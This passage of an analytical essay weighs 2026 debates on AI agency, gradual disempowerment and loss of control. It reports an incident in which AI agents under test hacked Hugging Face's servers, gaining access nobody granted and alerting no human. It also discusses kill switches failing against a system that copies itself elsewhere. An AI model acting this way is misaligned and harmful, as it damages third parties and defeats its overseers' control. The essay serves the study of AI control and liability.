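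*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines theories of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control through many small changes instead of a sudden takeover. It quotes one prediction of a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy that ends at a tipping point. The paper criticises two of these theories, but they still show that a slow change could be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest reply is that slow change gives institutions time to respond, but that time helps only if people notice what they are losing and still have the power to reclaim it.

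**How much agency AI has or will have.** *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on the law of AI agents, argues that agency depends on the surrounding software, not on how advanced a model is. It says a leading model that only writes text has no agency, while an older model that runs in a loop and can alter a database is "highly agentic". A customer can indeed turn a fairly passive model into an agent after its developer has released it, but the paper exaggerates how little the model matters. The ability to alter a database is efficacy rather than agency, and a weak model in a loop may choose poor steps and give up at the first obstacle.

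Estimating how much agency AI will have therefore partly means predicting what people will do. Margaryan describes present machines, while Aguirre is concerned with what companies are trying to build, so evidence that today's chatbots lack intentions doesn't refute a warning about future systems.

Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that people can limit AI's agency and still have all its benefits if it remains a human tool. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) agrees, and borrows the social critic Ivan Illich's distinction between tools that their users control and tools that make people dependent. It favours specialised systems and a "non-agentic scientist AI" that would help with discoveries without acting for itself.

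Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI to remain a tool, but they disagree with Aguirre about how hard this will be. Aguirre wants society to "close the Gates" to uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence, while Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures are unnecessary and would do harm. The calculation from Korinek and colleagues' model suggests that "all of the benefits" is too optimistic, since AI that only assists people adds less to GDP, though it raises wages more. People might reasonably accept that trade, but competing companies may not.

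### Replies to the incidents of 2026

The summer's incidents, especially the break-in at Hugging Face, challenged the view that control is easy. Narayanan and Kapoor responded on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI neglected known precautions that would have prevented the attack. They also agree with safety researchers that the problem is urgent, and now say that controlling increasingly capable agents is an unsolved problem. They want companies to invest more in control, and the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do.

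They admit three mistakes. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others. They also paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

The last mistake matters most for the question of agency. Their 2025 guide said that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That rule is sensible for a technology without agency, since a new design for an electric motor can't hurt anyone outside the workshop. But a system that chooses its own steps can have effects before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before the research model had any customers.

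The incident also weakens the separation of capability from power. Nobody gave the agents access to Hugging Face's servers, and they gained it by hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents can carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but they attribute this to properties unique to that field and recommend specific defences. The separation holds better where power depends on laboratories, vehicles or other people's consent, though it could fail there too if an agent used stolen money or false identities to obtain them.

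Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis". In their account, the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. This fits the evidence, but OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, and agents with a different aim could have done more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether companies will change their behaviour, and treat the outcome as a test of their framework.

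Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but argues that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. The article claims no special expertise in AI. The argument about control does not require volition in the sense of a free or conscious will, because a defender had to anticipate the agents' choices whether or not they had one.

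### Companies, states and working animals

Harari's claim that AI is the first technology to make its own decisions is open to dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, because automated planning and learning from feedback both have long histories. People have also used much older agents, including animals they breed for particular jobs and companies and states they create through legal documents.

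| | Who sets the goal? | Who chooses the steps? | How long without direction? | Does it persist when obstructed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheepdog | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Company | Medium | High | High | High |
| State | High | High | High | High |

A sheepdog has end goals that no shepherd gave it, such as food and companionship. A company's owners usually set the broad aim of making money, and its managers choose the business. A state can change its own constitution and aims. The company gets the same ratings as the group of agents on the message board in July 2026.

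Harari could reply that a dog is not an invention and that a company makes decisions only through people. TeamDay's *Yuval Noah Harari* summarises his view that the law already treats corporations, rivers and even gods as persons, but that AI could actually function as a person. This distinction is fair, and it supports the narrower claim that AI may be the first manufactured device with a good deal of agency and no living being making its decisions. People had already made or bred other agents for their own use.

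These older agents show that people can control something without giving it their own goals. A shepherd uses a dog's instinct to chase instead of removing it. Auditors, contracts and courts constrain companies, and many states divide power among institutions that check one another. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on external control.

The record also includes failures. The English Crown chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade, but the company later raised an army and conquered much of India. Letters between London and India took months, so officials in India often acted before the directors could object. Parliament began to regulate the company seriously in 1773, but the Crown did not take over its rule in India until 1858, after a major rebellion. People had regained control by then, but Indians, who never had a say in the charter, had suffered great harm.

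Controls on companies also rely on the people inside them, who can refuse orders or go to the police, and who may be deterred by the threat of prison. None of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human, and nobody can imprison a model. Rival institutions check each other because their members have different interests, but thousands of copies of one model may share the same faults.

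Animals are a reassuring precedent mainly because their abilities are limited. The Roman historian Livy describes elephant drivers who carried a mallet and chisel to kill an elephant that turned on its own side. This worked because the driver sat within reach and the elephant did not know what the chisel was for. An emergency switch would be less reliable against an AI system that understood the switch or had copied itself to another computer.

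The law on animals is a better model for AI than the chisel. Under the traditional English rule, the keeper of a wild animal was liable for the harm it did even if the keeper had been careful, and the keeper of a tame animal was liable after learning that it was dangerous. Courts did not have to decide what the animal intended. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to hold AI companies liable for their agents also avoids the question of intent. But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and few companies could pay for the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.
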